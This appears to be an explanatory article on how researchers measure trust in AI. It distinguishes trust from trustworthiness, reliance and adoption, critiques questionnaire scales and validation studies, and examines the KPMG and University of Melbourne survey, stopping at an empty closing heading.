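# When trust metrics measure adoption rather than trustworthiness

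## Trust, trustworthiness and use: what each word means and what a score can show

Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and public policy mostly measure trust in artificial intelligence by asking people questions, such as whether they trust a chatbot, would act on its advice or would ride in a self-driving car. They then combine the answers into a score. Companies and public bodies sometimes cite these scores as evidence about the technology itself, for example that a product works well or that a service is ready for wider use.

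A trust score alone can't show that a system is trustworthy. It records how confident people say they are, and people can feel confident in a system that is wrong four times in ten or uneasy about one that rarely fails. The score is informative about the system only if people's confidence is tied to the system's measured performance.

### Five quantities

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a loan officer who uses a program to score credit applicants. A wrong score can cost the bank money if an applicant the program rated as safe defaults. The program's accuracy doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it, and the officer's opinion of that accuracy may be mistaken. In a survey, the officer might claim to be willing to approve loans on the program's advice. When handling a real application, the officer either follows the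 advice or overrides it. The bank's managers may count how many branches run the program, but that number reflects the bank's purchasing as much as anyone's confidence in the program.

| Quantity | What it is | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | A property of the system and those who run it: whether it deserves trust for a given task | Tests, performance records, audits |
| Perceived trustworthiness | A person's belief about how trustworthy the system is | Survey questions about the system's qualities |
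| Willingness to rely | A stated readiness to act on the system's output | Survey questions, usually with a rating scale |
| Reliance | Behaviour: actually acting on the output | Observed decisions |
| Adoption | Use of the system, counted by users, frequency or hours | Usage logs, surveys of use |

Acceptance, meaning approval of a system's use, is a further attitude, and people can hold it towards a system they never touch.

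These quantities often rise and fall together, but not reliably enough for one to stand in for another. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, describes studies in which people reported trust in a system but did not use it, perhaps because the technology made them anxious or the stakes seemed high. It also describes a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree on the advice of either. Neither a survey nor a record of behaviour would, on its own, have shown both the participants' relative distrust of the AI advisers and their reliance on them.

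Adoption is even further from trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) point out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that people cooperate with colleagues they do not trust, for instance because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal or because they have no alternative. Similarly, an employee whose firm has bought one assistant and blocked the others will appear in the usage figures as a daily user even if they do not trust it. The figures also leave out what people do with the output. Someone who opens an assistant forty times a day but checks every line it produces relies on it very little.

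### Two definitions of trust

Mayer and colleagues, writing about people at work, defined trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", and theirs became the most widely used definition in the field. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting person, who may be unable to monitor or control it. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A supervisor who hands an important account to an employee, for example, will face the repercussions if the employee mishandles it. In their model, risk begins only when a person acts on the willingness to trust, which happens when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation.

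Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to autopilots, ship navigation and industrial controllers. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and the agent may be a machine. In their account, beliefs about the machine give rise to an attitude, the attitude contributes to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it, either because there is no time to engage it or because doing so seems not worth the effort.

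One definition treats trust as an intention and the other as an attitude, which has caused much confusion. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argue that the disagreement is mostly verbal. They call the attitude perceived trustworthiness and reserve the word "trust" for the willingness that results when people weigh that attitude against the risk they see. In their example, a driver may sincerely say that a car's navigation system finds the best route at rush hour, but still stay on the usual road when there is a line of brake lights ahead.

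Some philosophers reject both definitions when they are applied to machines. They hold that genuine trust is a relationship with someone who can have good will or respond to a commitment. Since a program can do neither, they argue, people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that, even if this is right, people do treat AI systems as things one can trust. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The dispute makes little difference to how scores should be read, because respondents hold the attitude whatever it is called.

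If trust is a willingness, researchers can measure it by asking people. Mayer and colleagues recommended measuring trust with a survey or something similar, and risk-taking through actual behaviour, because a person can be willing to take a risk without having taken it. Similarly, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) argues that a study of AI that records only reliance has not measured trust. A question about willingness to rely is therefore a reasonable measure of trust, provided it names a task. Mayer and colleagues answer the question "Do you trust them?" with "trust them to do what?", since skill at one task need not carry over to the next.

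The same model shows why the answer is a poor measure of trustworthiness. In it, trust depends on a person's general propensity to trust, which varies between people before they know anything about the other party, and on their perception of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The other party's actual record affects trust only through that perception. Two people can therefore give opposite answers about an identical system because one of them is more trusting by temperament. Systems of very different quality can also get the same answer from one person because they look alike from the outside. How much can be learned about the system from the answers depends on how well the respondents could observe it.

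### What trustworthiness consists of

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework's first version, has a list of the characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- validity and reliability: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it
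- safety: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountability and transparency: people can get information about the system, and someone answers for its outcomes
- explainability and interpretability: people can find out how it reached a decision and what the output means
- privacy: it respects people's control over their own data and identity
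- fairness: its makers and operators keep harmful bias in check

NIST's list includes neither popularity nor users' confidence. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition and the base for the other characteristics. Following an international standard, it defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In simpler terms, reliability is how often a system does a stated task correctly under stated conditions.

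NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and regards trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic. No single number, including accuracy, captures it. Comparing a trust score with a measured error rate can therefore show that a system does not deserve trust, because it is unreliable for the task, but cannot show that it does, because a reliable system may still fall short on privacy, security or fairness.

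### Well-placed trust

In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), a lecture given after the banking crisis, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to public debate that dwells on trust and hardly mentions trustworthiness. She argued that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, though misplaced trust can be valuable to people who dupe others. Her example was the investors who placed too much trust in the fraudster Bernard Madoff and handed him billions. Parents who refused the measles vaccine for their children made the opposite mistake and trusted too little. In a TEDx talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill concluded that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life."

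O'Neill's case against polls rests on a difference between attitudes and judgements. A pollster asks how far people trust doctors or journalists in general, and the answer expresses an attitude to a type of person, which people can keep whatever the evidence. A judgement is about a particular doctor and a particular claim, and it can be wrong. Polls are easy to conduct because they collect attitudes, but for the same reason, she argues, they yield no useful evidence of who is trustworthy. That evidence is harder to get because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. As an example of the bad inference, she cites advertisements claiming that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and objects that they can.

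Fifty thousand repeat customers are fair evidence that a biscuit tastes good, because anyone who eats one finds out at once, but they are no evidence of what it does to the arteries over thirty years. O'Neill's argument is strongest where mistakes are slow to surface or users lack the knowledge to spot them, and weakest where feedback is quick and clear. Many uses of AI are of the first kind, since people often ask a system a question because they do not know the answer.

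Lee and See use the engineering term "calibrated trust" for trust that matches what a system can do. People misuse a machine when they trust it beyond its capability. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Too little trust leads people to leave good machines unused, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See also describe the resolution of trust, which is how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust.

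Jacovi and colleagues also ask where the trust came from. They call a model trustworthy to a "contract", a specific behaviour the user expects of it, if the model is capable of keeping to that behaviour. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model's predictions because the interface looks polished. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together, since well-funded projects can afford both. But if the predictions got worse behind the same interface, this user would trust the model as much as before, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and colleagues mention "calibrated" as another word for warranted, but the two can differ. If the model is excellent, this user has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. A survey taken at that point would not reveal the problem, which would appear if a later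 version of the model were worse and the user trusted it just as much.

### Operationalisation and construct validity

Trust, like the quality of a school, cannot be observed directly, so researchers have to choose questions or observations to stand for it, a step called operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measure captures the concept it is named after. O'Neill gives the example of league tables that rank schools by average exam passes. The count of passes may be exact and still be a bad measure of schooling. The tables treat a pass in any subject as equivalent to a pass in any other, which is widely doubted, and if the exams become easier, the figures go up even though the pupils have learned no more.

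Validity depends on what someone uses a number for. Suppose 60 percent of respondents say they would rely on an AI system for medical questions. That figure may be a good measure of willingness to rely on the system, but it is a doubtful measure of how many people actually do, and it doesn't measure how often the system gives correct medical answers.

The wording of questionnaires can hide this. As Everett and colleagues note, many trust scales mix questions about the respondent's own trust with questions about the system's qualities, such as whether ChatGPT is reliable. Questions of the second kind appear to be about the system, but a high average score on them still measures only what respondents believe. A measure can also miss trust itself. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because the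 user has nothing at stake.

### Two assistants with the same score

Measuring behaviour avoids the gap between what people say and what they do, but it does not by itself show whether a system deserves the reliance it gets. Suppose two AI assistants each answer 100 questions, and users act on 80 of the answers from each. Assistant A is right 90 times and Assistant B is right 60 times. The users cannot tell good answers from bad, so the 80 they act on are in effect a random draw. On average, they act on 8 wrong answers from Assistant A and 32 from Assistant B.

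| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that users accept | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers among them | 72 | 48 |
| Wrong answers among them | 8 | 32 |
| Right answers that users reject | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong answers that users reject | 2 | 8 |

The acceptance rate is 80 percent in both cases, but users of Assistant B act on four times as many wrong answers. In general, if users accept a share *a* of *n* answers at random, and a share *p* of the answers is right, they act on *a* × (1 − *p*) × *n* wrong ones. The acceptance rate measures only *a*, so someone has to check the answers to find *p*.

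The problem with the score remains even if users do not accept answers at random. With Assistant A, users would at worst accept all 10 wrong answers. With Assistant B, even users with perfect judgement would accept at least 20 wrong answers if they accepted 80, because only 60 are right. At this acceptance rate, the best case with B is therefore worse than the worst case with A. People with good judgement would accept fewer of B's answers, and the acceptance rate would then begin to reflect reliability. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and researchers' formulas for it all require the correct answers as an input.

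Now suppose that A and B are the same product a year apart. An update has made its answers less accurate but no less fluent, and users still accept 80 in 100. The acceptance rate would look flat on a chart, even though people were acting on four times as many wrong answers as before.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a laboratory test for warranted trust. Researchers measure people's trust in a model, change how trustworthy the model is, for instance by handicapping it or improving its predictions, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Researchers can't degrade a fleet of cars or a search engine to see how an opinion poll changes, but for any published score they can ask, as a thought experiment, how the score would change if the system became less reliable and nobody noticed.

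## Trust questionnaires in human-computer interaction research

In the 1980s, many companies bought office software that their employees left unused, and researchers wanted to predict which programs people would use. The best-known answer is Fred Davis's 1989 technology acceptance model. It uses two beliefs to predict a person's intention to use a system, which then leads to actual use. Perceived usefulness is how much the person thinks the system would improve their work, and perceived ease of use is how little effort they expect it to take. In the model, a system's real quality affects use only through what people believe about it. That was reasonable for email and word processors, because Davis wanted to explain uptake, and office workers could see for themselves whether a letter had come out right.

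Researchers added trust to these models when they began studying online shopping. A website can be useful and easy to use and still cheat its customers, so Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) added trust in the seller as another predictor of people's intention to use an online shop. In 2002, McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar published a trust questionnaire for visitors to a website that offered legal advice. They separated trusting beliefs, for example that the site is competent and honest, from trusting intentions, such as being willing to follow its advice, and modeled the beliefs as leading to the intentions.

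Researchers who study AI inherited this interest in uptake. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) says that trust matters to researchers and developers because it predicts people's willingness to use the technology. The distinction between trust and acceptance has also become less clear. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) counts Davis's model among current models of trust in AI, although Davis did not include trust in it.

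### What respondents rate

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. They collected words that people connect with trust in machines, sorted them statistically into a trust cluster and a distrust cluster, and drew 12 statements from both. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers who study AI often replace "the system" with "the AI" in these statements.

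Seven of the 12 statements express beliefs about the system, namely that it is deceptive, underhanded, likely to cause harm, dependable or reliable, that it provides security, and that it has integrity. Four describe the respondent's attitude as suspicious, wary, confident or trusting. The last, "I am familiar with the system", fits neither group, since a person can become familiar with a system through its frequent failures. In McGrath and colleagues' data, it had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale. None of the 12 statements is about using the system or acting on its output.

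McKnight's questionnaire does include such statements. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) adapted 11 of its items to measure trust in chatbots as a source of health information. Three items express beliefs that the chatbots are effective, honest and interested in the user's well-being. The other eight are about depending on the chatbots, giving them personal information or following their advice. In one, respondents say whether they would pay to use the hospital or clinic "backing these technologies", a question that suits a law firm's website better than a general-purpose chatbot. The researchers averaged all 11 answers into a single score called general trust.

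A newer scale, from *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025), has a similar mixture. It has 16 statements for people without expertise in AI and uses medical systems as its test case. Two statements cover each of eight factors: understandability, technical competence, reliability, helpfulness, personal attachment, user autonomy, faith and the credibility of the institution behind the system.

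| Kind of statement | Jian and co-authors | McKnight and co-authors, as adapted by Zhou and colleagues | Larasati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the system | "The system is reliable." | "I would characterize them as honest" | "The AI system responds the same way under the same conditions" (opening words) |
| Feeling or attitude | "I am wary of the system." | No separate item | "I feel in control" (opening words) |
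| Intention or wish to use | None | "I would confidently act on the advice I was given by them" | "always want to use it" (closing words) |

Some statements fit more than one row. A person who says they would "feel comfortable" acting on a chatbot's information is reporting both a feeling and an intention. One item in the 16-item scale combines liking the system with wanting to use it, so a respondent who likes a diagnostic app but has no reason to open it every day cannot answer accurately.

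The personal-attachment items also show how a statement can enter a trust scale without much evidence that it belongs there. Larasati and colleagues first asked 53 people to rate the importance of 18 draft statements on a seven-point scale. The statement about feeling a sense of loss if the app were suddenly unavailable averaged 3.0, while every other statement averaged at least 5. The final scale still includes a version of the sense-of-loss statement. Seven experts had reviewed the items, but they judged whether each one represented its factor. An item that represents personal attachment well measures trust only if attachment is part of trust, and people can become attached to an app they know to be unreliable.

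One of the two statements about faith has a different problem. Respondents who agree with it say that, when they are unsure about a result, they believe the system rather than themselves. In the same paper, Larasati and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and strong agreement with this statement comes close to describing that bias. The item may well measure trust, but agreement raises the score whether or not the system is right, so a high score does not distinguish a good product from a dangerous one.

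### How overlapping items produce a correlation

Trust scales can reasonably include items about intention. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, and the global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne also measures it as willingness to rely. This becomes a problem when researchers use such a scale to show that trust predicts the intention to use a system, because both measures then include intentions.

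A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Take a trust score *T* that averages three belief items and eight intention items, as in the health questionnaire. Let *B* be a person's average on the belief items and *W* their average on the intention items, so that *T* = (3*B* + 8*W*)/11. Now assume, as an extreme case, that *B* and *W* are completely unrelated and vary by the same amount. The correlation between *T* and *W* is then

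8 / √(3² + 8²) ≈ 0.94.

A researcher would normally compare the trust score with a separate question about intention, such as "Do you plan to use this chatbot?" If answers to that question correlate at 0.8 with *W* and not at all with *B*, they correlate with *T* at 0.8 × 0.94, or about 0.75. The researcher could then report that trust strongly predicts intention to use, even though that intention is uncorrelated with people's beliefs about the chatbot.

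In real data, beliefs and intentions tend to go together, so some of the correlation will be genuine, but the combined score doesn't show how much. The remedy is to report the parts separately, as McKnight's model allows. Zhou and colleagues reported them alongside the average, which they did not use to predict intentions. They found that people agreed more with the belief items than with the items about acting, sharing information or depending on the chatbot, a difference that the average alone would have hidden.

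Overlap can also occur when the scale contains no intention items. McGrath and colleagues asked people to read a short story about an AI system, fill in Jian's 12 items and then rate three statements about their intentions, including "I would follow the system's recommendation." Across the systems they tested, the item "I can trust the system" correlated with these intentions at between 0.81 and 0.92. Someone who has just read that an assistant recommended a bad phone plan will probably give the trust and intention statements low ratings for the same reason, rather than judging each separately.

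The researchers entered age, gender, education, general trust in people and in machines, and the version of the story into a statistical model before adding the trust score. In their first study, those variables explained between 35 and 64 percent of the variation in intentions, depending on the system, and adding the trust score raised this to between 73 and 88 percent. They take this as support for the scale's ability to predict intentions beyond what related variables can. The increase does show that the scale doesn't only repeat those variables, but the same increase would appear if the scale and the intention questions both recorded one opinion.

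Researchers who want to track trust during a task cannot keep interrupting people with 12 questions, so McGrath and colleagues also made a short version of the scale. Its three items ask how far respondents feel confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. One of the four criteria for selecting these items was how strongly each correlated with the intention to follow the system. When the researchers tested the short scale on new participants, models containing it explained 85 and 88 percent of the variation in intentions, compared with 80 and 76 percent for models containing the full scale. The new samples show that the correlation in the first data set wasn't due to chance. But because the items were chosen partly for that correlation, the models' better fit is weak evidence that the short scale is a better measure of trust.

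The short version also omits every statement about deception, harm or integrity. McGrath and colleagues infer that users judge AI mainly by its performance. Another possible explanation is that the selection criteria favoured statements close in meaning to "I would follow it", and statements about underhanded behaviour are further from that meaning.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, measured trust in an advisor separately from willingness to use the advisor again. Their 157 participants played students who planned a course schedule with a human advisor. In some versions the advisor missed an invalid course and later corrected the mistake, either alone or with the help of an AI assistant. The final schedule was correct in every version. Participants rated the advisor's expertise, integrity and benevolence, gave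 an overall trust rating from 1 to 100, and said how likely they would be to use the advisor again on a seven-point scale. Among those whose advisor worked without AI, the error lowered average trust from about 85 to 64 and the likelihood of reuse from 6.4 to 4.4.

Kim and colleagues asked about trust and reuse separately, so their results show that the error affected both. They could also have measured how closely the two were related, but did not, and they asked about reuse only for the human advisor. They treat reuse intention as a stand-in for behaviour, but participants only said how willing they were to reuse the advisor, and nobody in the study had to choose one a second time.

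### One score or two

Jian and co-authors treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. In their data, the two were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.95 to −0.96). Many later researchers therefore reversed the scores on the five negative items, so that a 7 for "deceptive" became a 1, and averaged all 12 answers.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice in an experiment with 1,485 US adults, first described in the 2024 preprint. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked properly and the other failed. The working car drove safely through a city, while the failing one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The working chatbot answered simple questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the failing one made errors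 such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in Jian's scale and several other questionnaires.

The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, a method for checking whether a proposed number of underlying quantities, or factors, can account for the way answers vary together. If a single attitude produced all 12 answers, one factor should reproduce the correlations between them. It did so badly. Two factors, one for the seven positive items and one for the five negative ones, did better:

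| Measure of fit | Usual target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index | at least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| Standardised root mean square residual | at most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Root mean square error of approximation | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The two-factor version is the better description but not a very good one, because it still misses one of the three targets by a wide margin. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately and not to reverse or combine the items.

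Combining the positive and negative items into one score can hide what respondents mean. Suppose someone who has never heard of a system marks "not at all" for all 12 statements. After the reversal, the five negative items count as 7 each and the seven positive ones as 1 each, so the average is 3.5. An experienced user with mixed feelings who marks 4 throughout averages 4. The two scores are almost the same, although the first person has no opinion and the second has formed one from experience. Separate scores for trust and distrust would distinguish these two people. They would also allow for someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it to find scientific literature, an example from Scharowski and colleagues. That person's high trust and high distrust may both be justified.

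McGrath and colleagues also found two factors in each of two samples of 270 people, but they averaged all 12 items because the answers were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. Alpha, which has a maximum of 1, rises when people who give high marks to one item also tend to give high marks to the others. A high alpha does not show that the items measure a single thing. The 16-item scale has an alpha of 0.95, yet when Larasati and colleagues fitted a single factor to the same answers, the comparative fit index was only 0.836. The advice to keep the scores separate has better support.

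Both teams acknowledge that the two factors may result from how the items are worded. All the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively. Some people read negative statements carelessly or tend to agree with any statement, and these habits can produce a second factor even if people hold only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues answer that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two were related to positive and negative emotions to different degrees. Neither study included positively worded distrust items, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

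In the 2024 version of the paper, Scharowski and colleagues also tested an eight-item scale that Hoffman and colleagues had compiled for AI from older questionnaires, including Jian's. The scale performed well statistically, but only one of its items is negatively worded, so researchers can hardly use it to measure distrust separately.

The early validation of the 16-item scale was thorough. Larasati and colleagues reviewed earlier theories, held a focus group, had experts judge 40 candidate statements and interviewed nine people about how they understood the remaining statements. They then gave the 16 statements to 300 people who had watched a two-minute video of a medical app, and later to 304 people who had tried prototypes. The eight-factor structure fitted the first set of answers well, and people who answered twice within an hour gave fairly similar ratings.

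Several of the factors were hard to tell apart. Ratings of reliability and helpfulness correlated at 0.94, which suggests that respondents had a general impression of the app and applied it to both. They seem to have had little else to go on, because they had to rate whether an app "consistently provides the results it is expected to produce" after a two-minute video, with no series of results to judge from.

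Larasati and colleagues also checked whether their 16 items predicted the answer to a single direct question about trust. They concluded that the scale's predictive validity "was not supported" because only three items had a significant effect. The test was probably too harsh. When items overlap this much, a regression can't separate their effects, and most will look unimportant even if together they predict the answer very well. The test also had the wrong target, since it compared one set of opinions with another. The researchers say that behaviour such as reliance would be a more appropriate test.

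### Visible and hidden failures

In the validation studies, trust scores fell sharply when participants could see that a system was untrustworthy, and this one result strongly favours the scales. The table gives average trust on the seven-point scale. Scharowski and colleagues used only the seven positive items, while McGrath and colleagues used all 12, so the sizes of the drops are not strictly comparable.

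| Study | System and type of failure | System behaves well | System fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Chatbot: wrong answers to simple questions | 4.57 | 2.00 |
| Scharowski and colleagues | Self-driving car: does not seem to slow for a pedestrian | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| McGrath and colleagues | Phone-plan assistant: recommends an unsuitable plan | 5.03 | 3.38 |
| McGrath and colleagues | Medical diagnosis app: poor performance | 4.66 | 2.66 |
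| McGrath and colleagues | Phone-plan assistant: puts paid listings first | 5.09 | 2.83 |

In the video experiment, the difference between good and bad systems accounted for 45 percent of the variation in trust scores, a very large effect for a questionnaire. The three-item scale was at least as sensitive to this difference as the full one. A useful trust scale must give different scores to a working chatbot and a broken one, and these scales distinguish good systems from bad ones for several products and for two kinds of failure, poor performance and dishonest behaviour.

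In each of these experiments, however, the researchers made sure that participants noticed the failure. Any adult knows that 50 is not bigger than 5,000. The low-integrity story about the phone-plan assistant tells participants that the assistant listed sponsored plans first without informing the customer, that better plans were on the second page, and that the customer ended up paying for a more expensive plan than necessary. A real customer would know only that they had asked for a plan and received one, and might have been quite satisfied. The score of 2.83 therefore comes from readers who knew about the hidden sponsorship, and the customer's own score could have been closer to 5.

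The experiments therefore measure how trust responds to failures that people recognise. How it responds to failures in general depends on how many people recognise them. If the wrong answers in the chatbot video had been about drug interactions, one viewer in ten might have spotted the mistakes, while the other nine rated the chatbot as if it had been right. Using the averages from the table, the group's score would then be 0.9 × 4.57 + 0.1 × 2.00, or about 4.3. A chatbot that got everything wrong would score only about a quarter of a point less than one that got everything right, and sampling error could easily hide that difference in a small survey.

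Trust scores can also change when the system has not. In an experiment on health information, Zhou and colleagues showed 500 people the same five chatbot conversations, with answers generated by ChatGPT. One group saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a set of cards that explained the risks of chatbots with examples. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the first group and 2.73 among those who had read the cards, and it fell further when the cards dealt specifically with health.

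This drop in trust may well have been an improvement. Among people who hadn't read the cards, those who understood language models less trusted them more, and the cards narrowed that gap. But someone who saw only the two trust averages might conclude that the group that read the cards had used a worse product. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.97 out of 5 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

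In the course-planning study, the AI assistant was right every time it intervened, and some participants watched it catch a mistake that the human advisor had missed. Kim and colleagues expected this to raise trust in the assistant, but found no significant difference in trust between participants who had seen it catch a mistake and those who had not. Only 109 people rated the assistant, so the study could have missed a small effect. The researchers also suggest that participants had little basis for judging the assistant, because it never explained its corrections and never got one wrong.

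People's temperament also affects trust scores, and it seems to matter most when a system looks good. McGrath and colleagues measured each participant's general tendency to trust machines before giving them a description of a system. Among those who read the same favourable description, this tendency correlated with the trust score at between 0.41 and 0.67 in the first study. Among those who read about a poorly performing system, the correlation was close to zero. Most products on the market look competent to their users, so temperament has more influence on how much people trust them.

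### Trust scores and behaviour

None of the validation studies recorded whether people relied on a system. McGrath and colleagues measured intentions, partly because the theory of planned behaviour, which is related to the theory behind Davis's model, treats intention as the immediate cause of action. They acknowledge that people do not always do what they intend, for example because of social pressure or because the action proves difficult.

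Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared a trust score with actual choices. They gave 208 people eight factual claims to assess, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's prediction, its stated certainty and two evidence documents they could open. They then chose whether to use the prediction or do more research. Half of the predictions were wrong. After the last claim, participants filled in the "Trust Belief & Intention" questionnaire, which covers both beliefs and intentions.

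People with higher trust scores used the AI's predictions more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.425. Trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variance in how often people followed the predictions. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 64 percent of people with above-average trust would also rely on the AI more than average, and the other 36 percent would rely on it less.

The figure is far below the correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between "I can trust the system" and stated intentions. Part of the gap is probably the difference between what people say they will do and what they do, but the studies also differ in design. McGrath and colleagues combined readers of good and bad stories, and the stories pushed trust and intention up or down together, while everyone in the fact-checking study judged the same eight predictions. A single experiment is also not enough to establish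 how closely trust and reliance are related in general.

Participants rated their trust after making their choices, so the direction of cause is unclear. Trust may have led them to follow the system, or following it often may have led them to describe themselves as trusting. Those who found more of its mistakes may also have come to trust it less and use it less.

The opportunity to check may also have weakened the link. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and participants cited the evidence as the basis for their decisions more often than anything else they were shown. They used 73 percent of the correct predictions and 36 percent of the incorrect ones, so they had some success telling them apart. Warren and colleagues calculated the correlation with trust across all the predictions, so it doesn't show whether the more trusting participants gained by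 accepting more correct predictions or lost by accepting more incorrect ones. To find out, a researcher would have to compare each choice with the right answer.

Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) in which a task's complexity and uncertainty affected how much people relied on an AI system but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it. People may rely on a system more because a problem is hard, without thinking better of it, and a trust questionnaire would not detect this change in reliance.

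## The KPMG and University of Melbourne survey: trust as willingness to rely

Participants in the laboratory studies rated a system they had just watched, tried or read about, while opinion surveys ask the general public similar questions about whole classes of AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, report one of the largest of these surveys, which covered 48,340 adults in 47 countries and ran online from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the study. Press releases and news articles mostly repeat one result, that only 46 percent of people are willing to trust AI.

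### From a definition to 46 percent

Gillespie and colleagues follow Mayer and co-authors in defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, based on positive expectations of how it will operate. In their survey, people can show this willingness by relying on a system's output, such as a recommendation, or by sharing information with the system.

The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of four topics: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources (for hiring and promotion) or AI in general. After reading a short description of the topic, respondents rated seven trust items, including how willing they were to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", to share personal information so that a system could perform a task, and simply to trust AI systems.

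Respondents answer on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle. Gillespie and colleagues count the three points above the middle as trust, which puts 46 percent of respondents in that group. Another 19 percent fall in the middle and 35 percent below it. The average score was between 3.9 and 4.0 for three of the topics and 4.3 for healthcare, so the average answer was close to neutral.

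The same report contains three other figures that readers often see next to the 46 percent:

| Figure | Question | Answers that count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | How willing are you to trust AI? | "Somewhat willing" or higher | 46% |
| Perceived trustworthiness | Do you agree that AI is accurate, helpful, safe and ethical? | "Somewhat agree" or higher | 58% |
| Acceptance | To what extent do you accept or approve of the use of AI? | "Moderately" or higher | 72% |
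| Regular use | How often do you intentionally use AI tools? | "Every few months" or more often | 66% |

The gap between acceptance and trust depends heavily on where the researchers cut each scale, so subtracting one figure from the other does not establish that about a quarter of people accept AI without trusting it. The middle answer counts towards acceptance but not towards trust. Without it, acceptance would fall from 72 to 33 percent, and with it, trust would rise from 46 to 65 percent. There is some reason to treat the two scales differently, since a person who "moderately" accepts AI expresses some approval, while one who is "neither willing nor unwilling" expresses no willingness. Even so, it would be equally defensible to exclude the middle answer from both scales, which would make trust look more common than acceptance.

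The figure for use depends just as much on how use is defined. Only 38 percent of respondents use AI tools weekly or daily, fewer than the 46 percent who are willing to trust AI. The popular contrast between high use and low trust therefore requires counting people who use AI tools four times a year as regular users.

Combining reliance and information sharing in one score also affects the results. Healthcare AI is the most trusted application in 42 of the 47 countries, and 52 percent of respondents are willing to trust it. More respondents would share information with it (57 percent) than would rely on its output (48 percent). Gillespie and colleagues explain that patients expect to give information to those who treat them. Part of healthcare's lead in trust may therefore come from patients' long-standing habit of sharing information, which predates AI.

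Only 18 percent of respondents assigned to the topic of healthcare AI reported any experience with it, compared with 50 percent for generative AI, yet fewer people were willing to trust generative AI (44 percent) than healthcare AI. Respondents were told that healthcare AI is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease" and that doctors use it to inform their decisions. Most had never knowingly seen a result from such a system, so they were probably judging this description, and perhaps their doctors.

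### Trust, acceptance and use

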